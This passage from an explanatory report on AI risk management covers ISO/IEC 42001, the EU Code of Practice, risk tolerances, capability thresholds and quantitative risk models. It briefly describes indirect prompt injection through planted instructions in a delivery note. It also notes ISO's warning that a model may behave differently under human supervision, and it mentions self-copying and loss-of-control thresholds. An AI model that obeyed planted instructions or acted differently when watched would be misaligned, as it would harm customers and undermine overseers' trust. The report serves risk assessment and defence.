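Working on each framework separately can be wasteful. Dhiman describes organisations in which the security team works on ISO/IEC 42001, engineers adopt the NIST framework, and lawyers interpret the AI Act on their own. The teams end up with separate inventories of AI systems, separate risk registers and separate monitoring reports. Dhiman proposes a single library of controls and evidence for all three, but has not tested it in long-term field studies, so the size of any saving is unknown.

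A firm that extends its security management system by simply adding "AI" to the risk register will probably find the leaks and miss many other risks. Information security is about keeping information confidential, accurate and available. That covers the leak of an address, but not a fluent false answer about a customer's right to a refund, or an assistant that serves some groups of customers worse than others. For most firms that already hold the security certificate, the best course seems to be to extend the existing system but identify the risks afresh.

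### Covering a bought model

A firm that buys its model can include only its own part of the work in its management system, not the other company's training process, so it should start by working out what that part is. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the supply chain into foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. If the invented developer only connects the model to customer records, it is an integrator. If it also retrains the model, it is a fine-tuner, and under EU law it may become the provider of the modified model. The Berkeley profile likewise advises defining roles for upstream developers, downstream developers and deployers, as well as roles inside the firm.

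The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice can help buyers get information about a model. A supplier that has signed the transparency chapter must share the documentation meant for firms that build on its model. It must also answer their requests for further information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limits, within 14 days except in exceptional circumstances. The supplier can still protect its trade secrets, and most free and open-source models are exempt. The European Commission publishes the official version of the code, and Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025) is an unofficial copy of the full text.

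Fourteen days is too long if the assistant is already leaking addresses, so the hypothetical developer should negotiate an emergency contact. It should also negotiate notice before the supplier changes or withdraws a model version, and the right to stay on the old version while testing the new one. A small customer may not get all of these terms from a large supplier. If so, it has to rely more on its own tests and on limiting what the model can access, and it should explain that choice in its statement of applicability.

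### Who does what

ISO/IEC 42001 leaves most of the division of labour to the firm. The safety chapter of the Code of Practice is more specific, and the invented developer could copy its structure even though the chapter does not apply to it. In Zacherl's copy, Measure 8.1 names four responsibilities and describes an allocation that is enough to fulfil the measure, if it suits the risks:

- Oversight is supervision of the whole risk management process. It belongs to a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or to a suitable independent body.
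- Ownership is the job of managing the risks and the response to serious incidents. It belongs to the executives whose work creates the risks, such as the head of research or product, who delegate parts of it to the managers below them.
- Support and monitoring includes conducting risk assessments and checking how the owners manage the process. It belongs to an executive such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development.
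- Assurance is advice to the board or independent body on whether the process is adequate. It belongs to someone such as the head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate.

Smaller firms can give oversight to one board member and have the board itself assess the process periodically, but they still need at least one executive for support and monitoring. At the hypothetical developer, a non-executive director could oversee the process, the head of product would own the risk of a leak, and the head of security would handle support and monitoring. An outside auditor could provide assurance.

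Measure 8.2 requires boards to oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power, because people responsible for managing risk can do little without these resources. Computing power is easy to forget, but a risk officer without enough of it to test the model has to rely on the results that the product team chooses to share.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) explains how to interpret these rules. It finds that Measure 8.1 needs the most clarification and provides a detailed checklist for it, along with priorities for the measures on resources and risk culture. The report interprets the Code by its wording, context and purpose, considers the EU principle of proportionality, and relates the measures to good practice in other safety-critical industries. It also notes that providers have to describe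 in their safety frameworks how they allocate responsibility. They must notify the AI Office of these frameworks, so the regulator can see, before anything goes wrong, who is meant to be responsible.

Outside evaluators look for much the same structure. The criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) include a risk officer with sufficient resources, a central risk team, an internal audit function involved in AI governance, and a board committee that oversees decisions involving risk. These criteria apply to what a framework contains, so a developer could meet them on paper even if nobody consulted its risk officer.

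### A logistics company's assistant

*TVS Sidekick* (Reyero Lobo, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the UK business of TVS Supply Chain Solutions, a logistics company, built an assistant on large language models and began to apply ISO/IEC 42001. The paper is an inside account, since some of the researchers work for the company. Employees use the assistant, Sidekick, through Microsoft Teams. Like the invented customer-service assistant, it uses retrieval-augmented generation, here to answer questions from company documents, software code and the website. TVS is both its developer and its deployer.

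The company already had management systems for information security, quality, health and safety, business continuity and the environment. It first mapped the clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 onto these systems, which left it to focus on AI risks, monitoring and measurement, and continuous improvement rather than context, leadership, roles, objectives and training. This suggests an existing system can supply much of the general structure, but the parts specific to AI still need new work.

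Keeping up with current risks was one of the main challenges. TVS already had a method for periodically grading risks by likelihood and impact, but someone had to know which risks to grade. The AI team therefore started a database of research on the performance, safety and regulation of language models, which staff could read as full papers or access through Sidekick. This is a sensible way to keep a small team informed, but when a paper describes a new kind of attack, someone still has to test whether the attack works on Sidekick and update the risk register.

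Measurement was at an earlier stage. The monitoring system tracked messages, users, response times and messages per session, broken down by department and type of question. It recorded more than 500 prompts in March and April 2025 and more than 250 in May and June. These figures show whether people use the assistant, but they would not reveal whether it showed confidential files to the wrong employees. Reyero Lobo and colleagues present them as a starting point for measures of performance and safety, and mention channels for reporting incidents as one possible next step.

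For continuous improvement, the team interviewed 24 members of the IT department. Sixteen praised the way Sidekick found information, and 13 said it lacked technical detail, a particular problem for developers working in an old programming language with little documentation. Eight raised concerns such as privacy, job security and the disclosure of clients' information. The interviewees had no major objections as long as Sidekick had the right information and access levels. Failing to meet that condition is close to the central risk of any assistant that retrieves records, so the condition deserves a separate test. Interviews with IT staff alone could not show how other departments would use the system or what they would fail to notice.

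TVS had not finished the implementation when the paper appeared, so readers can learn from the case where the effort went but not whether the management system reduced harm. The paper also wrongly calls ISO/IEC 42001 a harmonised standard, which could lead other companies to expect a presumption of conformity.

### How the work goes wrong

The most damaging error can be setting the wrong scope at the start. Suppose the invented developer also sells a tool that sorts emails, and sets up its management system for that tool alone. It could follow every clause and still never assess the assistant, which is the product with access to customer records. A subtler error is to include the assistant but leave out the lookup code because another team maintains it. Clause 4 requires the firm to document its scope, so a business customer can ask to see that document and check whether it names the product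 they are buying.

Responsibility for a risk can also fall to someone without the authority to act on it. The risk register may name a privacy manager as the owner of the leak risk while the head of product decides what to release. If a test finds a leak two days before a launch, the privacy manager can raise the problem but cannot stop the launch. The Code avoids this by giving ownership to the executives who run research and products. They can stop a release, but they also have the strongest commercial reasons not to. The risk officer is more independent, but the Code's description of that role does not include a veto.

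Signatories must decide whether to proceed based on whether the risks are acceptable, and other firms could adopt a similar rule. The invented developer could block every release until a designated manager has accepted the residual risk in writing, and let the head of security take any disagreement to the director in charge of oversight. Staff also have to be willing to use these powers. The Code's signs of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys showing that employees are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against those who report risks to the authorities.

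Risk registers tend to go out of date through oversight. The hypothetical developer might assess its assistant in January, replace the model in March and add a tool for changing delivery addresses in May. A manager who consults the register in June would still find the January estimate, and would accept a risk assessed for an earlier version of the product. Keeping separate registers makes this more likely, because an update to one may not be copied to the others. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* favours a dashboard that brings all the risk information together, but people can also forget to update a dashboard they fill in by hand. A better arrangement is to record the model version, instructions and tools behind each estimate, and have the release software compare them with what the team is about to ship. If they differ, the software holds the release until the risk's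 owner has reviewed the entry.

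## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

A manager needs criteria for deciding whether to accept a residual risk. Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor prEN 18228, the draft European standard from CEN-CENELEC, sets an acceptable level, so a firm that follows either has to set its own. The draft does require a provider to set objective criteria through one process for each residual risk and another for the overall residual risk. Its annexes cover interferences with fundamental rights and the evidence behind the criteria.

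### Fixing the limit before the results

A team has to set its risk criteria before it sees the results, or it can adjust the limit to fit them. OpenAI's handling of a model called Astra shows what can happen when a developer sets only half of a criterion in advance.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defined a "Critical" level of cyber capability. One way for a model to reach it is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI had not yet worked out which safeguards such a model would need, and its rule was to halt further development until it had. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached this level. Eleven days later it was rewriting the framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety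 rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model met the threshold. The company released Astra two days later with stronger protections, described in its *Safety overview* (2026).

The capability threshold was useful here. OpenAI had written it almost sixteen months earlier and applied it to its own flagship product. But the company was revising its rules when it already had Astra's results. Although the safeguards may well be adequate, an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI chose the standard to match the risk or because Astra could meet it.

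Changing a criterion later is sometimes right. In 2024, according to the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic downgraded its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own. Reaching it would now prompt more tests instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards, because Anthropic no longer believed that the original threshold warranted them. Outsiders cannot tell from such a change alone whether a company has learned something or wants to avoid a burden. A developer can at least date its criteria, record the reason for each change, and require approval from someone who is not responsible for the launch.

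### Grades in a matrix

A firm can turn a grid of likelihood against severity into a criterion for acceptable risk by deciding which cells it will accept. People without statistical training can use the grid, and they can use it to grade harms that have no obvious price, such as humiliation. However, a grid can rank two risks in the wrong order.

Suppose a firm's lowest likelihood band covers events with less than a 10% chance of happening in a year, and its next band covers those with a 10% to 50% chance. The firm calls damage between €10,000 and €1 million "moderate". It rates the risk of moderate damage "low" in the lowest band and "medium" in the next.

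| Invented risk | Chance in a year | Damage if it happens | Grade | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken refunds | 12% | €20,000 | Medium | €2,400 |
| Corrupted billing records | 9% | €900,000 | Low | €81,000 |

The firm would deal with the refunds first, although the expected damage from the billing records is about 34 times as large. The two amounts of damage differ 45-fold but fall in the same band, so the ranking depends on a difference of three percentage points in likelihood. Narrower bands make such errors smaller but do not remove them. Bands also give a team that wants to launch a reason to lower an estimate from 11% to 9%.

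Grades are also hard to add up. Twenty risks each graded "low" may together exceed what the firm would accept from a single source. Ziosi and colleagues warn that risk scores can hide uncertainty and suggest more precision than the evidence supports, particularly when people use them to compare different kinds of risk. A matrix is good enough for a first sort of a long risk register, but it is a poor rule for deciding on a release.

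### Limits on the harm itself

Regulators in older industries often set numerical limits on the risk of harm. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one such event in 114,155 years of continuous flight. Ziosi and colleagues report that in the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, operators have to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

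A numerical limit addresses what people care about and lets outsiders compare firms. But the unit of time matters. Campos and colleagues give the example of a tolerance of "no more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If the risk stayed at that level and each year were independent, the chance of at least one such event in a decade would be about 65%.

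The main weakness of numerical limits is the lack of evidence for estimating some risks. Aircraft fly millions of hours, so engineers can check many of their estimates against experience, but nobody has a record of pandemics caused with the help of AI. Estimates for rare catastrophes have to come largely from expert judgement, so the firm may be comparing a precise limit with a guess. Some harms are also hard to quantify. It is hard to say how many unfair rejections by a hiring tool would be tolerable, or whether that is even a proper question to ask. Numerical limits work best for harms that are frequent enough to observe and similar enough to count, such as leaks of customer data.

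### Capability thresholds

Most frontier developers instead set a level of model capability that calls for new safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published policies and identifies capability thresholds as a common element. These thresholds are practical because a developer can test before release whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen, without estimating how many novices want to make one.

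Capability thresholds also leave out the conditions in which a model is used. The same capability poses little danger behind strict access controls and a great deal in a free public product, and the danger changes with the number of attackers and the state of society's defences. Ziosi and colleagues add that capability thresholds are poorly suited to some harms, such as violations of fundamental rights. For example, the invented customer-service assistant has to be able to read out addresses to do its job, and whether an address belongs to the person asking has little to do with how capable the model is.

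Tests can also miss capabilities that better tools or prompts would later bring out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* therefore treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified tests in 2024 because it thought they could miss new risks or be too cautious. It asked instead for an argument that a model was far enough from the threshold. This approach probably uses the evidence better, but it leaves more to the judgement of the developer's staff.

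### Comparisons with what exists

European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from its French initials, that requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones. Comparing systems this way avoids the awkward task of stating how many deaths are acceptable. It also seems fair, since banning a product that is safer than its alternative can lead to more deaths.

The result then depends on the baseline, and AI developers use several. For biological weapons, OpenAI compares the help a model gives with the help available from tools in 2021. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its misuse thresholds relative to a world without generative AI. But when Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may also consider what other public models can do. Google reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if a rival's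 model is equally capable and has few safeguards.

Each such decision can be reasonable while total risk keeps rising. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, the risk can more than double after eight releases. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. Comparing each model with a baseline from a fixed date avoids this, though the comparison gets harder as the baseline gets older.

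Human performance is a natural baseline when people already do the job. But an assistant that leaks information at the same rate per conversation as the staff it replaces will leak ten times as much if it handles ten times as many conversations. The errors may also differ in kind, because a bug can repeat the same disclosure until someone notices, while a clerk usually misdirects one letter.

### From a tolerance to a pair of indicators

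Campos and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, combine a limit on harm with a test that a developer can run. They start with a risk tolerance, the level of risk that the developer commits not to exceed. A risk model then describes, step by step, how the AI could lead to the harm, with an estimate for each step. The developer uses this model to derive thresholds for two measurements. The risk indicator is a proxy for the level of risk, such as a score on a dangerous-capability test, and the control indicator is a proxy for how well the mitigations work. The thresholds form an "if-then" pair: if the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own.

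An invented pair for cyberattacks shows the arithmetic. The tolerance is one successful break-in a year at a large company that would have failed without the model. The developer expects criminals to try to use the model for this 200 times a year. Experts estimate that once a model solves 60% of a set of intrusion tasks, 5% of those attempts will succeed because of its help, unless something stops them. That would mean ten extra break-ins a year, so the safeguards have to stop nine out of ten attempts:

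Required share stopped = 1 − tolerance ÷ (attempts × added chance of success) = 1 − 1 ÷ (200 × 0.05) = 90%

In the complete pair, a model that solves at least 60% of the tasks must have safeguards that stop at least 90% of attempts in tests by people who try hard to get past them. Fixing any two of the three quantities determines the third. If a stronger model raised the added chance of success to 20%, the safeguards would have to stop 97.5% of attempts. If the best available safeguards stopped only 80%, the developer could accept an added chance of at most 2.5%, and so would need a less capable model. Campos and colleagues consider this the usual situation for the gravest risks, because few mitigations exist. They want a developer that cannot reach the required control level to stop development until it can.

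The result depends heavily on the expert estimate. If the true figure were 15% instead of 5%, safeguards that stop 90% of attempts would let through three break-ins a year, three times the tolerance. The formula also treats attempts as independent, while a real attacker who fails can rephrase the request and try again. Campos and colleagues propose making such estimates with a Delphi survey, in which experts answer in several rounds and revise their answers after seeing the others'. They would ask the experts, for example, which task a model must master to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by ten percentage points. The answers would still be judgements, but a critic can see the 5%, dispute it and recalculate the result, which nobody can do with a grade of "medium". The developer can also do nearly all of this work before training the model, when it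 has no results to protect.

### What the companies and the EU Code have set

OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it meets California's frontier AI law and the EU's Code of Practice. The framework's definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable and material risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to more than $1 billion in damage or losses, in a single incident. The older *Preparedness Framework*, which remains in use, uses the term "severe harm" only for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or that cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it set this threshold high so that the worst risks get enough attention.

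Both definitions concern how bad an outcome must be before the framework covers it. Neither gives the probability that OpenAI would accept, so neither is a tolerance in the sense that Campos and colleagues use. Anthropic and Google do not give one either. Their thresholds describe capabilities:

| | OpenAI (*Preparedness Framework*) | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High: gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
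| Cyberattacks | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of relevant flaws | No separate threshold | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
| Automated AI research | Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, for several months | Could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly through automation | Can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost |
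| What follows | High: security controls, and safeguards against misuse before release where misuse is the risk. Critical: safeguards during development too | Planned safeguards and published risk analysis, with a stricter standard recommended for the whole industry | Mitigations, then a review of residual risk before external release |

The rules for accepting residual risk are looser than the thresholds. Google accepts a model that has reached a misuse threshold if, among other things, mitigations have brought the residual risk "to an acceptable level". It lists what it will consider, such as how well the mitigations work and how widely it will release the model, but not what level would be acceptable. OpenAI likewise withholds a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, but gives no figure for those levels. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025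 framework, objects that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance and concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment". This is fair about the safeguards but too harsh on the thresholds, which did oblige OpenAI to treat Astra differently.

The EU Code makes this practice more uniform. A signatory defines tiers for each systemic risk based on model capabilities, and may add risk estimates or other metrics. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The developer then compares its results with the tiers and checks its mitigations against the measured risk, as a template by METR (2025) describes. OpenAI has three tiers each for cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and loss of control. It has not yet published any for harmful manipulation, where it expects to rely mostly on monitoring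 after release.

The Code also requires a safety margin. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the margin has to allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and safeguards that people bypass. They found that developers often left it out. The newer frameworks do better. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, and Google sets "alert thresholds" meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. The Code does not fix the size of the margin or the acceptable level of risk, so two signatories can comply while accepting very different levels of risk.

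### Who should set the limit

Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the level of risk that society is willing to accept from AI, and therefore want regulators to set it through a democratic process. Airlines likewise do not set the acceptable crash rate for their own aircraft. A developer gains from an early release while other people bear most of any harm, so the limit it sets for itself will tend to be too high even if everyone involved is honest.

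The case for letting developers set the limits is that they know the technology better than regulators and can revise the limits faster. Aviation regulators could draw on decades of accidents and a fairly stable technology. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". A regulator might need a public consultation for each revision, and could be left enforcing a number that no longer measured the danger. Verification is also difficult. OpenAI acknowledges in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that it is hard to make safety arguments for AI as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

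Competition weakens the developers' case. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from a stricter set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while the rest continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay in some cases, for example if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

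A limit that depends on what competitors do is weakest when competition is most intense, though Anthropic may be right about the effects of pausing alone. The company itself concludes that third parties should probably govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. OpenAI made a related proposal for shared thresholds, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary from 1 December. Both companies are arguing for common limits, which is hard to reconcile with the view that each developer should choose its own.

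The method of Campos and colleagues suggests dividing the work between a public body and developers. The public body should decide how many deaths to risk, and at what probability, because this is a question of values on which engineers have no special authority. Developers can then work out which test score corresponds to that risk, provided that outsiders can check their reasoning. This is a technical question whose answer changes with every generation of models, and developers can answer it faster than a public body. Until a regulator sets a tolerance, Campos and colleagues want developers to state their own openly and consult the public. An open statement is better than none, because a firm that chooses its safeguards has already accepted some level of risk.

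### A limit for the invented assistant

The developer of the invented customer-service assistant sets a limit of 2 wrongful disclosures a month. At 2 million conversations a month, that is 1 per million. Each conversation that leaks another customer's data counts as one disclosure. The developer writes this down, along with its reasons, before testing the assistant.

One reason for the limit is a comparison with human staff. Suppose that employees of the businesses that will use the assistant handled 12 million similar enquiries last year, with 60 recorded wrongful disclosures. That is 5 per million, or 10 a month at the assistant's volume, so the limit is a fifth of the human rate. The real human rate is probably higher, because some mistakes go unreported. A stricter limit for the software is still sensible, since a single software fault can affect many customers before anyone reacts.

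The developer can check that figure by considering how severe the disclosures would be. Most would probably be embarrassing or annoying, such as a stranger learning what someone ordered. A few could cause serious harm, such as a violent former partner learning someone's new address. Suppose specialists in fraud and domestic abuse estimate that 1 disclosure in 200 leads to serious harm. At 24 disclosures a year, the developer should expect about one serious case every eight years, compared with one every 20 months if staff handled the same enquiries. If the specialists estimate 1 in 20 instead, the same limit would allow more than one serious case a year, and the developer ought to lower it.

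No amount of testing could show that the assistant meets a limit of zero. Applying that limit literally would also mean sending the enquiries back to staff who, on these figures, leak more. A limit above zero is only a test of whether the product is safe enough to release and keep running. It does not make any disclosure lawful or excuse the developer from dealing with one.

The limit has to apply to the long-run average, because an assistant that averages exactly 2 disclosures a month would, by chance alone, produce 3 or more in about one month out of three. If the business grew to 4 million conversations a month, a limit of 1 per million would allow 4 disclosures a month, harming twice as many people even though the limit had not changed. The developer should therefore keep both the monthly limit and the per-million limit, and apply the stricter one until someone with the authority to accept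 the risk decides otherwise.

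## Identifying risks and estimating their size

A developer that has set a limit on harm needs an estimate of its system's risk to compare with that limit. It first has to work out what harm the system could do and how. Most teams start from a published list of risks so that they don't have to rediscover the common ones.

### Two lists of generative AI risks

ISO and IEC are drafting TS 25568 to fill gaps in their earlier standards. In their 2024 proposal form, *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*, they asked for objectives and risk sources specific to generative AI, and for more detail on how to analyse consequences and likelihood.

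ISO's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*, a public outline from the same year, has eight objectives that a developer can use to look for risks. The two it lists as new are that generated knowledge should pose no catastrophic threat, for example by making it easier to learn how to build a biological weapon, and that generated content should be as accurate as people expect. It refines three older objectives: human autonomy (which includes keeping a model under control), privacy and copyright, and security and resilience. The remaining three are fairness, transparency and accountability, and preventing systems from deceiving or inciting people across a whole society. These are also old, but generative AI makes them more important.

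The outline also lists sources of risk at each stage of a system's life, with a note on how generative AI changes each one:

| Stage | Sources of risk, and what generative AI changes |
|---|---|
| Inception | Objectives that conflict with law or ethics (worsened); badly divided accountability (refined) |
| Design and development | Training data and data annotation (both refined and worsened); learning algorithm (refined); reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings steer the training (new) |
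| Verification and validation | Test data and test procedure (unchanged) |
| Deployment | Insecure environment, unprotected model, flaws in the model (unchanged) |
| Operation and monitoring | Users' input and other input at run time (refined); generated content (new); malicious use (refined and worsened); lack of transparency (worsened) |
| Continuous validation | Data poisoning, or planting harmful data for the model to learn from (worsened) |
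| Re-evaluation | Insufficient evaluation, wrong mitigation (unchanged) |
| Retirement | Incomplete disposal of data or model (unchanged) |

These notes help a firm that already has a risk register for older AI systems by showing which entries need new work. The "unchanged" entries are somewhat doubtful, especially those on testing, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. ISO also warns that a model trained on human feedback may behave differently under human supervision, which is usually present during testing.

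The outline lists who should deal with each source of risk. For example, the provider, the data provider and the customer share responsibility for input at run time. That suits the hypothetical customer-service assistant, whose deployer keeps the records. But the clauses on analysing consequences and likelihood are still empty headings, even though this analysis is one of the reasons for the project.

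NIST's generative AI profile, NIST AI 600-1, published in July 2024, lists twelve risks. Five concern what a system produces: confabulation (NIST's word for hallucination), dangerous or hateful content, obscene or abusive content, harmful bias and homogenisation, and damage to information integrity, such as mass disinformation. Another four concern data privacy, information security, intellectual property, and information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The last three are environmental impacts, the risks of building on other firms' components, and "human-AI configuration", which includes relying too heavily on a system or becoming attached to it.

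The ISO outline includes a model escaping its operators' control under human autonomy, but NIST has no entry for this. The outline has the word "environment" in a heading but nothing below it about the energy that large models use. Both lists concentrate on content, and neither has an entry for the harm a system can do through actions such as issuing refunds or changing a delivery address, even when its text is unobjectionable. Neither list has an entry for lost jobs, although the ISO/IEC proposal mentions the effect on many professions.

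Other lists have different gaps. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) compares several, including one with thirteen categories of systemic risk, among them the economy, power and warfare. A developer could combine all the lists and still miss a risk. Ziosi and colleagues repeat a warning that taxonomies can seem more complete than they are.

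A developer using either list would quickly identify leaks of personal data as a risk for the invented assistant, but neither list fits the assistant well. Under the ISO outline's privacy objective, generated content should contain no personal information, so the assistant would fail by reading a customer their own address. The harm depends on who receives the information, and the developer has to add that detail itself.

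### From a list entry to a scenario

"Data privacy" is a topic, and nobody can estimate the probability of a topic. A scenario is a chain of events specific enough to estimate. It starts with a hazard and an event, continues to a hazardous situation, in which the hazard can reach a person, and ends in harm. One scenario for the assistant could look like this:

- Hazard: the model's input contains text from customer records.
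- Event: a man asks about a delivery, and the record search also fetches the file of his former wife, who has the same surname. The reply includes her new address.
- Hazardous situation: he knows where she lives.
- Harm: he goes there and attacks her, or she has to move again.

A developer that follows the draft European standard can stop at the event, which is also the easiest point at which to count.

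The same hazard leads to other scenarios. A clerk may have merged two customers' files. Someone may have planted instructions in a delivery note that the assistant later retrieves, an attack called indirect prompt injection. Each scenario needs its own entry in the risk register, because a better name search would not fix a merged file.

Ziosi and colleagues describe several established ways to find such chains. In a hazard and operability study, a team applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a design. For the assistant's record search, "more" leads to the scenario above, in which the code fetches more records than it should, and "no" leads to one in which the code finds no records and the model makes up an order history. In a fishbone analysis, the team starts with an event, such as the leaked address, and works backwards to its possible causes.

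Incident databases are another source for identifying risks. They mostly contain what people chose to report, often because it had attracted attention, so a leak that nobody noticed will be missing.

None of these techniques can cover every message a customer might type. For the assistant, spending an afternoon with the deployer's complaints staff would probably add more useful scenarios than consulting another taxonomy.

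### Impact assessment

ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on impact assessment, the study of how an AI system may affect people, groups and society. According to ISO/IEC's proposal for TS 25568, the guidance also covers the system's foreseeable applications and explains how to fit the assessment into an organisation's risk management.

An impact assessment starts with the people the system could affect, while the organisation's own risk assessment starts with its goals and what could get in their way. For the hypothetical assistant, the people affected include the deployer's customers, the neighbour whose name is on file because she takes in their parcels, and the staff who used to answer customers' questions.

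The two also differ in how they treat effects that are certain. Ziosi and colleagues note that impact assessments can include a system's intended effects. If a deployer buys the assistant to replace 40 call-centre workers, their job losses are part of the plan, so nobody would enter them in a register of things that might go wrong. An assistant that always answers worse in Polish than in English could also be left out, because it does this every day and no single event draws attention to it.

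The impact assessment and the risk assessment use much of the same evidence. For both, a developer needs to know how often its system leaks customers' addresses, but the impact assessment covers the harm to those customers, while the risk assessment covers the developer's legal problems and lost contracts. It makes sense to do the impact assessment first, because its results feed into the risk assessment and it is easier to add an affected person before the team has agreed on its list of risks.

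### What tests and experts can measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of scored tasks. It measures what a model can do under test conditions, and a developer can easily repeat it for each new version. The score may understate what the model can do in real use. Ziosi and colleagues point out that testers may allow a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than it will have there. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can also change the score.

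A model's accuracy on a single try can greatly overstate its reliability in a product that has to work every time. For example, if a model answers easy questions correctly 97% of the time and each try is independent, it would get the same question right five times in a row only about 86% of the time.

If the model always fails on the same few questions, repeating the questions will not lower its score. A developer therefore has to ask each question several times, in slightly different wording, to find out how consistent the model is.

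The score a developer needs depends on the risk. A criminal who wants working malware can keep asking until the model succeeds, so the developer needs to know the best the model can do. For leaks, the developer needs to know how often the model fails in ordinary use, and a high score on one try is weak evidence of that.

In red-teaming, experts attack the system to try to make it fail. A successful attack proves that the failure is possible and gives some idea of the effort it takes, but not how often it will happen in ordinary use. If a tester extracts an address on the fortieth attempt, that doesn't mean one customer conversation in forty will leak, because few customers are trying to extract addresses. A failed attack proves even less, particularly if the testers see only the system's outputs. Ziosi and colleagues cite research suggesting that tests limited to outputs miss risks.

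User studies measure what people do with a system. In an uplift study, researchers let some participants use the model, give others only ordinary tools, and compare how far each group gets. The difference indicates real harm more directly than a benchmark score does. But these studies are slow and expensive, and Ziosi and colleagues say AI companies have done too few of them, even on cyberattacks. The invented developer could run a milder version where test customers ask for a refund and researchers count how many act on a false answer.

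No test can measure some quantities, such as how many criminal groups will try to use a model next year. A developer can estimate these using expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for estimates and how sure they are of them. This measures what the experts believe, which may be the best evidence available but can be wrong even when they are confident.

### A quantitative model of ransomware

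A quantitative risk model links these measurements along a chain of events that leads to harm. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculate risk by multiplying how often the chain starts, how likely it is to run to the end, and how much harm results. Their organisation, SaferAI, has done much of the early work on these models. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes this method as one of two foundations of a small field. The other uses a network of linked probabilities to set risk thresholds.

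Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They worked in six steps:

1. They chose the scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method, then dropping the unrealistic and repetitive combinations. In one scenario, criminal groups of about ten people break into small and medium-sized firms, steal their data and encrypt it for ransom.
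2. They split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attacks each one makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage it does. They divided the attack itself into stages, such as getting in and moving through the network.
3. They estimated these numbers for a world without useful AI, from past cases, industry data and expert review.
4. They picked two benchmarks as risk indicators. Cybench has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws.
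5. They asked experts how each number would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given benchmark task.
6. They combined the answers by simulation, drawing values at random from one expert's ranges at a time, multiplying them, and repeating this many times.

For the ransomware scenario without AI, the calculation is simple:

10 groups × 200 attacks a year × 6.4% success × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

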